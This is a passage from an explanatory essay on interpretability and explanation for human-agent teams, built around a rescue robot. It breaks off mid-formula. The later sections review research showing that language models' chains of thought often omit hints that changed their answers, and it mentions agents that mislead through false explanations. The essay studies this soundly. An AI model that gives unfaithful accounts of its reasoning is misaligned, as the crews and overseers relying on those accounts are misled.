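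Other researchers have continued this line of work. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines models that combine many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) examines additive models.

Gambhir and colleagues suggest a different measure that also needs no observer. They compare interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. On this view, interpretability depends mainly on a model's form. Newton's law of gravitation would be equally interpretable with a different constant, and the robot's tree would be no harder to read with a limit of 65 percent instead of 60. But they offer this only as an analogy, and no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

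### Changes that must make no difference

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) reintroduce the user in an idealised form. They borrow the idea of symmetry from physics and geometry, where some property stays the same when something else changes. They start with premises about what a particular person or group can understand, then turn each premise into a symmetry and each symmetry into a constraint that an engineer can measure or build into a model. Different premises lead to a different theory, much as different postulates lead to different geometries.

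They work this out for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to score how far each concept applies, and a limited capacity for calculation. A model has to satisfy three premises for this user:

1. *The concepts must mean the same to both.* If a change makes a room more unstable by the user's score, it must also raise the model's score for "unstable". The size of the rise doesn't matter.
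2. *The output must depend only on the concepts.* If repainting a door changes none of the concept scores, it must not change the output.
3. *The concepts must combine in a form that the user can handle.* If she can handle straight lines, for example, the output f at a concept score c must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side, f(c) = ½(f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)). The function c² fails because the average is c² + δ².

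The second premise leads to the most useful measurement:

violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² ÷ rank(∇f)

The columns of Q_c are perpendicular unit vectors that span the input directions in which a small change alters the concept scores, and the columns of Q_f do the same for the output. With one concept and one output, the formula reduces to 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The robot in the earlier example decides by heat, but its display gives sound as the reason. Its output responds only to heat and the concept "loud" responds only to sound, so the directions are at right angles and the violation is 1, the maximum. If the output responded equally to heat and sound, the violation would be 0.5.

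This test exposes the false display before the robot reaches a warm, silent room, and unlike causal abstraction it doesn't require anyone to match neurons with concepts. However, it needs an output that varies smoothly, and most small changes in heat don't switch the output between "search" and "skip". An engineer would therefore have to use the score the network calculates before it outputs a word.

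Barbiero and colleagues prove that the violation is 0 exactly when every direction that affects the output at that point also affects the concepts. They also prove that a model that receives only the concept scores satisfies the second premise everywhere. Their proof for shared meaning is weaker because it covers only pairs of training examples that the user has already ordered, and at most as many pairs as the input has dimensions. The robot's input has three raw readings, so the proof covers at most three pairs, which is enough to order four rooms.

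Shared meaning is also easy to get wrong in practice. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image with increasing amounts of red and tested three image-and-text models on them. The models disagreed with one another in most cases, and often with the true order of redness. Two of them could change their answer when the images in a pair were swapped.

### Does the trade-off with accuracy disappear?

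The mathematics in Barbiero and colleagues' paper gives a reason to doubt their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design". They write I(Y; C) for how much the concepts C reveal about the right answer Y, and I(Y; Z) for how much the whole input Z reveals about it. Since a model calculates the concepts from the input, I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z). If the concepts leave out something that matters, a model that uses only the concepts has less information for predicting Y.

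To fix this, they add a second component, the residual, which receives the whole input and contributes to the answer. They train the readable component separately so that the residual can't influence it, and anyone can switch the residual off afterwards.

In tests on small language models with 623 concepts, the model that used only concepts had a perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap. With the residual switched off, the best version's perplexity rose to about that of the concept-only model.

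So the accuracy came from the residual, the component that the concepts don't explain. Barbiero and colleagues say the combined model satisfies the second premise, but if the residual depends on something outside the concepts, the answer can change while every concept score stays the same. On the rescue robot, the readable component might support "skip" because the room is unstable, while the residual might change the answer to "search" because of the texture of a wall. The teammate would see only the concepts. The design is still useful because an engineer can measure how much the residual contributes to each decision, but she has to report that amount along with the concepts.

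The third premise is also looser in its mathematical form than in words. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate it with a rule of a thousand conditions, which no person could process. But their language models satisfy the formal version because each prediction is a linear function of 623 concepts, and few people could weigh 623 numbers. In a separate test of Steerling-8B, a large language model built around concepts, they found that predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its 33,000 labelled concepts. They accept that even 500 are difficult to inspect. The formal version would need to limit the number of concepts as well as the form of the function.

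The first and third premises describe vocabulary and complexity, which are parts of explicitness. The second is a condition of faithfulness, since it rules out influences that the user can't see. Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, a model can be checked against them by calculation, without a user study. They leave the choice of premises to studies of people, and they don't know whether their three premises are enough.

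An engineer could therefore prove that the rescue robot's answer depends only on "warm", "loud" and "unstable", and that it is a weighted sum of the three. She would still have to ask firefighters to rank some rooms by loudness to find out whether the robot's use of "loud" matches theirs, and time them at a doorway to find out whether they can do the sum.

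## Which definitions suit an agent that acts as a teammate?

So far, the firefighters have had to understand one answer at a time. Rosenfeld and Richardson's definitions suit that task because they pair each record with a target, such as "skip" for Room C. But a robot teammate also has goals and plans, carries out long sequences of actions, and works beside a person who reacts to what it does.

An engineer could extend the scheme to the robot by treating each of its positions as a record and its next move as the target. A local interpretation would then explain a single turn, such as "left, because the door on the right is shut". The teammate still wouldn't know where the robot was going, and whether a turn makes sense depends partly on the turns that follow it. The scheme also treats her only as a reader, and the target for Room C is the same whoever reads about it. But if the robot's screen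 shows "Next: room 13", she will probably take room 14 herself, which changes what the robot should do afterwards.

Verhagen and colleagues class these definitions as data-driven because they concern how a model gets from input to output. Goal-driven explanation concerns an agent's reasons for acting. People already look for such reasons, so somebody who sees a robot enter a burning house may assume it is there to save a victim. Woodgate and colleagues add that earlier work mostly considers a single exchange between one person and one system. In a team, information goes out of date, and some behaviour arises only when agents interact. For example, two robots with perfectly readable decision trees can block each other in a doorway, and an engineer who read either tree alone wouldn't predict this.

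### The long way to room 20

Research on planning has its own set of overlapping terms. To sort them out, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, compare two versions of a planning problem. Each version contains the possible actions and their effects, the current state and the goal. The robot plans with its own version, while the observer judges the plan by hers. They define three properties, all of them matters of degree:

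- *Explicability* is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a known goal.
- *Legibility* is how far the robot's actions narrow down its possible goals.
- *Predictability* is how far its actions narrow down the possible plans, given a known goal.

Suppose the robot is in a lobby and its goal is room 20. The route is 30 metres by the north corridor and 50 metres by the south corridor. Room 16 and the stairs both open off the south corridor. The robot has detected that part of the north corridor's floor has collapsed, but the teammate doesn't know this. She sees the robot turn south.

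*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2020 paper, expresses legibility and predictability as probabilities and explicability as a distance:

legibility = P(real goal | actions so far)

predictability = P(rest of the plan | actions so far, observer's model of the robot)

explicability rises as the distance between the plan and the nearest expected plan falls

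If the teammate knows that the goal is room 20, she expects the robot to take the north corridor. If we measure the distance between plans by extra length, the robot's plan is 20 metres from the one she expected, so it isn't very explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot whose arm sticks out and might hit a wall. Its detour looks wasteful to an observer who hasn't allowed for the arm.

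The same plan is highly predictable after the first turn. If the robot can't go back, only one way to room 20 remains, so she knows the rest of the route even though she finds it odd. Conversely, if both corridors were 30 metres long, either would match her expectations, but she couldn't tell beforehand which one the robot would take.

Now suppose she doesn't know the goal and considers room 20, room 16 and the stairs equally likely. She expects the robot to take the shortest route nine times in ten. A robot going to room 16 or the stairs would therefore turn south with a probability of 0.9, and one going to room 20 with a probability of 0.1. After the turn, she gives room 20 a probability of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 5 percent. It was 33 percent before the robot moved, so the turn has misled her.

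Chakraborti and colleagues' formula for legibility would miss this because it counts the goals that still fit, regardless of whether the real one is among them. After the turn, an observer who assumes that the robot always takes the shortest route would rule out room 20, leaving two goals instead of three, so the robot would count as more legible. The probability of the real goal is a better measure for a rescue crew.

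### Changing the teammate's model

The robot could avoid puzzling her by taking the north corridor, but the floor won't hold it. It can instead send a message: "Part of the north corridor's floor has collapsed." Chakraborti and colleagues call this kind of explanation *model reconciliation*. The agent conveys the differences between its model and the person's until she agrees that its plan was the best one under the circumstances. If M is her model and ε is the change to it, the explanation succeeds when:

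cost of the robot's plan in M + ε = lowest cost of any plan in M + ε

Before the message, the robot's route is 50 metres long in her model and the best route is 30 metres. The message rules out the 30-metre route, so the robot's route becomes the best one left.

| Property | After the turn | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability: extra distance compared with her expected route | 20 metres | 0 metres |
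| Legibility: the probability she gives to room 20 if she doesn't know the goal | 5% | 33% |
| Predictability: ways on to room 20 if she knows the goal | One | One |

The message makes the plan explicable but doesn't reveal the goal. With the north corridor closed, the robot would turn south whether it was heading for room 16, the stairs or room 20. Unless the screen also shows "Goal: room 20", she can't rule out the first two until the robot has passed them.

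Explicability, legibility and predictability describe behaviour, so they apply even to a robot without a screen. They are closer to explicitness than to faithfulness because they depend on what a particular observer can infer from watching the robot. Explicability doesn't require faithfulness. If the north corridor were safe, and the robot took it because its network favoured green carpets, the route would still be what the observer expected. Legibility requires her to be right about the goal if it is scored by the probability she assigns to the robot's real goal. Predictability resembles simulatability over a series of moves, and she can predict every move while being wrong about the reason.

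Model reconciliation comes closest to an interpretation in Rosenfeld and Richardson's sense, since it conveys part of the model the robot plans with. But the condition about costs doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a false report of a fire in the north corridor would also make the southern route look best. Chakraborti and colleagues cite research on agents that lie in this way. A faithful version also requires every change to bring the person's model closer to the robot's, though the robot's own model may still be wrong about the floor.

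Explicitness is also still a problem. Chakraborti and colleagues note that almost all of this research assumes a perfectly rational observer. If one of two corridors is closed, anybody can see that the other is left. But if the plan covered forty rooms, the teammate might understand every word about the floor and still not know whether the robot had chosen the best order.

Some researchers have tried to learn people's expectations from their feedback, for example by asking them to label the purpose of each action. But people can label every action in a plan they didn't expect. They may also report what they would like the robot to do instead of what they think it will do. And a model learned from a crowd may not match the expectations of the particular firefighter who has to work with the robot.

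Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicability will matter less as people get used to an agent's quirks. A teammate who has seen the robot avoid weak floors all month won't need a message about every detour. She will still need to know where it is going, so that she can go somewhere else. This fits the 2015 experiments they cite, in which Anca Dragan and colleagues found legibility more desirable than predictability when people and robots worked together. However, all the definitions in their survey assume a passive observer, who watches the robot and has no task of her own.

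### Who is in control?

Rosenfeld and Richardson consider cooperation in their three levels of need for explanation: not helpful, beneficial and critical. The levels depend on adjustable autonomy, the idea that designers can divide control between a person and an agent in different proportions. In their view, explanations matter when the two share control, but not when either has all of it.

Rosenfeld and Richardson give two tests for whether an explanation is "critical", and these can conflict. One is whether the task depends on the explanation, as it does when a tutoring program has to give a student hints. The other is whether users would reject the system without it. A rescue crew might accept a robot that never explained anything, but then search many rooms twice. Explanations would then be critical to the task but not to acceptance. Rosenfeld and Richardson call an explanation beneficial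 if it helps but the system could work at peak efficiency without it, which is hard to establish unless someone has tried the system both with and without explanations.

Their claim about full control is also doubtful for robots. A robot that makes all its own decisions still shares corridors with people, who need to know which rooms it will take. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes researchers' warnings that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as an agent's autonomy increases. If so, more autonomy could increase the need for explanation.

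None of the experiments below tested the three levels directly. That would require testing the same robot at several levels of control, with and without explanations. The closest experiment varied how much the person and the robot depended on each other, but not who made the decisions.

### Two kinds of trust

Rosenfeld and Richardson also borrow a distinction from research on trust between people at work. *Knowledge-based trust* depends on being able to predict the other party. *Identification-based trust* depends on understanding each other's desires and intentions, and takes more time, information and interaction to develop. They propose that a non-transparent interpretation may be enough for knowledge-based trust, but that identification-based trust requires transparency.

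The first half is plausible, because a teammate can learn to predict the network robot from its surrogate tree, at least in most rooms. The second half doesn't follow from their definitions, because transparency concerns the model's logic, while identification-based trust concerns goals. A crew that has memorized the three-question tree may still not know where the robot is going. Legibility is therefore more relevant to this kind of trust than the condition I ≃ L.

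Rosenfeld and Richardson present both halves as suggestions and report no experiment on either. In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) tested part of the idea behind knowledge-based trust. Each agent shared its actions, what it knew about the surroundings, both, or both with explanations. The agents did not differ significantly in measured predictability. The task was simple, so people may have been able to predict the agent from very little information.

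Another suggestion is that transparent explanations can restore trust after a suspected mistake. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a robot decline to help the player immediately in an interactive firefighting game. The 38 participants lost a similar amount of trust at first whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but trust recovered better over time when it did. The study compared an explanation with none, so it can't show that the explanation had to be transparent.

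Transparency doesn't always increase trust. Woodgate and colleagues cite research in which more transparency raised people's trust in agents with individualistic strategies but lowered it in agents that cooperated unconditionally.

### Disclosing robots and explaining robots

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) compared a robot that discloses what it is doing with one that also explains why. They ran an online experiment with 72 participants, who each worked with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each pair had up to ten minutes to find eight injured victims, including a dog and a cat, in a building with nine areas and deliver them in a set order.

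Four groups of 18 each worked with a different version of the robot. The silent version communicated only when it needed help. The disclosing version reported its actions and findings, such as which area it was moving to. The explaining version added a reason, for example that the area was the closest unsearched one. The adaptive version gave most of its explanations only once and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes. The robots otherwise behaved the same way.

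Everyone did the task twice. With low interdependence, the person and the robot each had four victims, with separate delivery points. With high interdependence, they shared one list and one delivery point, and the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. Verhagen and colleagues paused each task twice to ask eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and what it was doing.

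| Result | Silent | Disclosing | Explaining | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the robot, low interdependence | 18% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| Correct answers about the robot, high interdependence | 56% | 59% | 71% | 69% |
| Average rank for trust | 33 | 85 | 84 | 88 |
| Average rank for team performance | 55 | 78 | 82 | 75 |

Each of the 72 people did the task twice, so the ranks run from 1 to 144. Higher ranks are better. The performance ranks in the table are averages over the two levels of interdependence.

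Nearly all the awareness questions had five possible answers, and people who worked separately from a silent robot scored no better than chance. They scored significantly higher with each of the three communicating robots. With high interdependence, only the explaining robot led to significantly higher scores than the silent one. However, two of the eight questions in that version asked which victims the robot couldn't carry or identify, and the explaining robot's messages contained the answers. Those two questions are worth 25 percentage points, so they could account for the whole 12-point gap between the explaining and disclosing robots.

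*Trust and reliance.* People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better, but there was no evidence that explaining increased either trust or perceived understanding more than disclosing did. Verhagen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of victims that the person found first but the robot rescued. Reliance was higher with the explaining robot than with the silent one, possibly because people who knew the robot was going to fetch a victim left it to do so. Explanations did not measurably increase people's workload.

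The performance score combined the time left, the share of victims rescued and the share delivered in the right order. Interdependence had a significant effect on this score, but Verhagen and colleagues report no significant effect for the robot's style of communication. Teams with a silent robot ranked lowest, and 18 people is a small group, so communication may have a benefit that this experiment was too small to detect.

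Teams performed better when the person knew more about the robot. Each extra percentage point of correct answers was associated with 0.27 more points of performance when interdependence was high, and 0.10 when it was low. Trust had no significant association with performance. The link between knowledge and performance is only a correlation, and a team that is doing well may leave the person more time to watch the robot. But it suggests that a designer who wants a better team should measure what people know about the robot before asking how much they trust it.

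*Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, tested agents that adapted their explanations to a person's workload, performance or trust, or varied them at random. Personalised explanations could increase satisfaction and trust, but they could also reduce performance. A fire service that relied on its crews' preferences might therefore choose the version that made them perform worse.

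Explanations can also change who feels responsible. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied agents that divide morally sensitive decisions between themselves and a person. People preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and they took on greater moral responsibility when the agent explained the potential consequences. Measuring trust or speed would not reveal this effect, which matters when the decision is whether to leave somebody in an unstable room.

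### Eight kinds of advice

The robots in Verhagen's experiments gave one kind of reason, in short sentences. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants read short paragraphs about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and in the main part of the study 5 of its 14 suggestions were wrong.

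Afterwards, participants rated the agent's explainability on a 30-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 210.

| What people saw with the suggestion | Explainability score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer | 177 | 64.7 |
| Three similar earlier cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
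| The share of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| A decision tree with three checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| Nothing | 158 | 63.1 |
| A probability for each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated probabilities significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, and only the first kind in the table scored significantly higher than no explanation. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust, the number of correct answers, the time people took, or how often they followed the agent's advice, good or bad.

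People who gave higher explainability ratings tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56) and to answer slightly more accurately (0.15). The first correlation does not confirm that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy, although Silva and colleagues say it does. People who liked the agent for some other reason may have rated both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly, and changing the explanation did not significantly change trust. It is also unclear how well the questionnaire measures explainability, since people who received no explanation still gave an average of more than 5 out of 7 per item.

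This experiment can't show whether faithful explanations work better, because the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, including those that supported the agent's wrong answers. The decision tree looked like a transparent model, but no model had used it to reach the answer. The participants were comparing what Rosenfeld and Richardson call justifications.

### Acceptance and results

Recent studies with other agents show a similar gap between what people report and how well they perform. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested explanations of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by acting and receiving rewards. People who received explanations reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034) and a clearly lower mental load. They weren't significantly faster in any of the four scenarios. They took about 4 percent less time overall, but that difference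 could easily be chance.

Sharing goals can make an agent more legible, but it doesn't necessarily make the team more effective. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that when an agent shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, people thought the collaboration was better, but performance did not improve. Sharing a goal probably helps only if people don't already know it and have time to change their plans.

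Most of this evidence comes from on-screen studies, where robots can't physically get in people's way. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared the two settings. In the virtual setting, people with better awareness of the situation performed better on both parts of the task. Trust wasn't significantly associated with performance in either setting. By the last trial, people working with real robots reported a higher workload, and they had to hurry from room to room. A message that is easy to read at a desk may be harder to read while moving around a building.

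The experiments support the claim that explanations can make people more willing to accept an agent. They offer much less evidence that explanations improve team performance, though several were too small to rule out a modest benefit. These results are encouraging if acceptance is what makes an explanation critical, as in one of Rosenfeld and Richardson's two tests. But acceptance helps a rescue crew only if the robot's advice is good or the crew can tell when it isn't.

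### Measuring what people do with an explanation

Reinforcement learning researchers often test explanations without involving people, or ask people only for their opinions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that researchers should also measure *actionability*, defined as the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour. It proposes different measures for engineers looking for faults and for people who work alongside an agent.

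| Measure | Question about the rescue robot | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it turn? | People may guess; says little about a long plan |
| Goal | What did its designers reward it for? | Needs a separately trained agent for each possible goal |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do in the next minute? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to turn north? | The smallest change is expensive to calculate |
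| Task completion | How many survivors does the team bring out? | The team may do well without explanations |
| Conflict | How often do the two search the same room or block each other? | Hard to measure |

The first four are for finding faults, and the last two are for teams. Asking people to predict the agent's next action tests predictability, and asking them to identify its goal resembles a test of legibility. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest measuring how long people take in both settings, though they warn that this measure is noisy.

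A designer who wants a high score on the prediction tests could remove the information that a teammate needs most. If a tester asks which room comes next, for example, the explanation can't include "Next: room 13", because that would give away the answer. Counting survivors or blocked doorways doesn't create this problem, because the robot can disclose anything that helps.

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their measures with a small game in which a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons, and they still see a place for people's opinions alongside observed behaviour. But their definition of actionability doesn't require the change in behaviour to be an improvement, so a polished argument for a wrong "skip" would be highly actionable if it persuaded everybody to walk past the room. A tester should therefore record separately how often people follow good advice and how often they overrule bad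 advice. Silva and colleagues could do this because they had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

A team experiment could test faithfulness in the same way. Suppose two crews work with the robot that decides by heat. One crew's screen gives heat as the reason, and the other's gives sound. In ordinary rooms, where heat and sound agree, the crews may trust the robot equally and rescue the same number of people. The tester would then send both crews to the warm, silent room, where the robot's answer is "search", and count how many people in each crew overrule the robot.

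## Can an agent built on a language model explain itself faithfully?

The crews in the warm, silent room could get different reasons from identical robots because someone outside the network had chosen what each screen displayed. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the network with a language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of human writing to generate text piece by piece. Software puts the three readings into a sentence for the model, which replies "search" or "skip". If the teammate types "Why did you skip room 12?", the same model answers her in clear English.

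In the restated formula, the interpretation function I was separate from the learned model f. Here f does both jobs. With x for the readings, y for the decision and q for the teammate's question:

y = f(x)

account = f(x, y, q)

The account is another output of f, and it need not describe how f arrived at y. It will usually be highly explicit, because the model can adjust its wording to the reader and answer follow-up questions, but it may not be faithful. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that language models learn to imitate how people explain human decisions. The model could therefore give the false reason "No sign of a person in the room" as fluently as the true one.

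### Reasoning before the answer

A language model can also write first and decide afterwards. In a *chain of thought*, it sets out intermediate steps before it answers, and everything it has written becomes part of its input:

c = f(x)

y = f(x, c)

A model's chain of thought can influence its answer, but an explanation written after the answer can't. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into their reasoning.

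Writing the reasoning before the answer is weak evidence that the reasoning produced the answer. The model's answer may already be fixed as "skip" before it writes its first sentence. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this post-hoc reasoning, even though it is written before the answer. They add that it could still be faithful. Similarly, a firefighter who decides in an instant may describe her reason correctly a minute later.

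Developers now train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they act or answer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), this training rewards the final result and mostly leaves the chain of thought unsupervised. The reasoning is therefore under less pressure to look good than the message to the user is, and the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about this divergence in models whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who claims that a robot "disclosed" its reason should specify whether the reason appeared in the chain of thought, the message or both.

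### Altering the written reasoning

An engineer can test whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose the model writes this about room 12: "Collapse risk is 70 percent. The limit is 60. The room is too unstable. Skip." The engineer changes the first sentence to "Collapse risk is 40 percent", deletes the rest and lets the model continue. If it writes that 40 is below the limit, mentions the warm spot and answers "search", the altered sentence affected the answer. If it answers "skip" again, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered sentence or corrected it using the reading of 70, which is still in its input.

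Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and generated 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken one and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30 percent of an imaginary people own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so the share of people with at least four is 7.2 percent. When the mistaken sentence used 20 instead of 24, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent.

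The last two columns below show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
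| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its written steps for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, where it was nearly always right without them. But it didn't always benefit from the steps when it relied on them. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on the text questions they made accuracy worse.

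A chain of thought might also help the model in ways that a reader can't see. The extra length could give the network more room to calculate, or the wording could encode hidden information. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy over having no reasoning. They also had a model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both results are evidence against these hidden benefits, at least in the model they tested.

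On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully, and that someone who needs faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model. These conclusions go further than the test supports, because it measures only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A large model that can add 264 and 964 without writing anything down will give the same answer with or without its steps, but the steps may still describe what it does. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning and compare the text with it.

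### Planting a hint

A tester can also influence the answer in a known way and see whether the model admits it. She first asks a question x, then asks it again with a hint h that points to a different answer. She counts only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer:

score = 1 if the chain of thought mentions h, otherwise 0

Suppose the model answers "search" for room 15, where the sound score is 3. The tester then adds the line "The crew chief thinks this room should be skipped", and the model changes its answer to "skip". Its reasoning scores 0 if it is "A sound score of 3 is too weak to suggest a survivor", and 1 if it includes "The chief advises against this room".

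*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. According to Lanham and colleagues, the question followed worked examples that biased the model towards one answer. The model's answer matched the bias, but its chain of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples.

These were ordinary language models that researchers had prompted to reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the hint test to models specially trained to reason and found that these models also often left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) report in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the Anthropic researchers still considered the chain of thought useful for noticing undesired behaviour, but cautioned against relying on it alone.

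Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with three small models and three kinds of hint: the opinion of a Stanford professor, a label in the question's metadata, and black squares beside the suggested answer. The chain of thought omitted the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where the hint changed the answer. For a larger reasoning model and a larger ordinary model, the rate fell as low as 65 percent on one set of questions. The exact figures are uncertain because the separate language model used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones.

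They dispute what the omissions mean, arguing that a few sentences can't include everything that influenced a network, so a chain of thought may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They offer three kinds of evidence for this.

Other tests gave a different result. When researchers substituted an ellipsis for chains of thought that had failed the hint test, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one. The text had influenced those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

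Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion and batches of 16, the chance was close to 90 percent for one of the small models and below 50 percent for the other two. For the metadata and the black squares, larger batches made little difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava had reasoned that extra attempts would not help if the unfaithfulness was genuine, so by their own standard the results for these two hints are evidence of genuine unfaithfulness. Even when one of 16 accounts mentions the hint, the teammate at the doorway may not see it, because they read only one.

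*The reasoning carries the hint's influence.* Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, xₕ the question with the hint, and cₕ the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing it. Two swaps separate the hint's own effect from the effect of the text:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model gives "skip" a probability of 0.2 in room 15. Adding the chief's line but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.5, so the direct effect is 0.3. Using the new reasoning without the chief's line raises it to 0.6, so the indirect effect is 0.4. The sentence about weak sounds pushes the model towards "skip" without mentioning the chief. In the small models, the professor's opinion had an indirect effect on every set of questions.

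This is good evidence that the text is part of how the model reaches its answer, but it doesn't make the text a good account of the decision. The teammate wants to know why the robot skipped room 15, and the chief's line made the difference. If she reads only that a sound score of 3 is too weak, she will wrongly expect the robot to skip similar rooms when the chief has expressed no opinion. The omission therefore makes the text misleading as well as incomplete.

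### Predicting the answer to an altered question

That false expectation is what Chen and colleagues set out to measure. An account has *counterfactual simulatability* if a reader can use it to work out what the model will answer when the question changes. In one of their examples, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They score the account by its precision:

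precision = correct predictions ÷ altered questions that the account settles

Suppose the robot says, "I skip every room with a collapse risk above 60 percent." A tester asks about rooms at 65, 75 and 90 percent, and about a warm room at 30 percent. The account implies that the robot will skip the first three rooms but doesn't imply what it will do with the last, so she doesn't count that one. If the robot skips the first two but searches the room at 90 percent, the precision is two thirds.

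Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. People predicted the models' answers to altered versions of the questions.

| Model | Precision, chain of thought | Precision, account given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 84% |

Guessing would give about 50 percent. Chen and colleagues expected the chain of thought to do better because the answer comes after it, but they found no clear difference. They also found almost no correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it (0.01 to 0.02), so a developer who trained a model to write explanations that people like would have little reason to expect more accurate ones.

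An explanation can be factually correct without describing how the model reaches its answers. GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, although the same explanation implies yes.

This test also needs a comparison with predictions people make without the account. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers before and after they saw its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

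The explanations helped far more when language models read them instead of people. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The model readers agreed with the human readers on only about 60 percent of predictions.

*The 2026 results.* Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of these tests, with 18 models that included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They see a problem with hint tests, which is that better models fall for fewer tricks and so leave less to measure. They instead took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven real datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five language models predicted the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. If a₀ is their accuracy without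 it and a₁ their accuracy with it:

gain = (a₁ − a₀) ÷ (1 − a₀)

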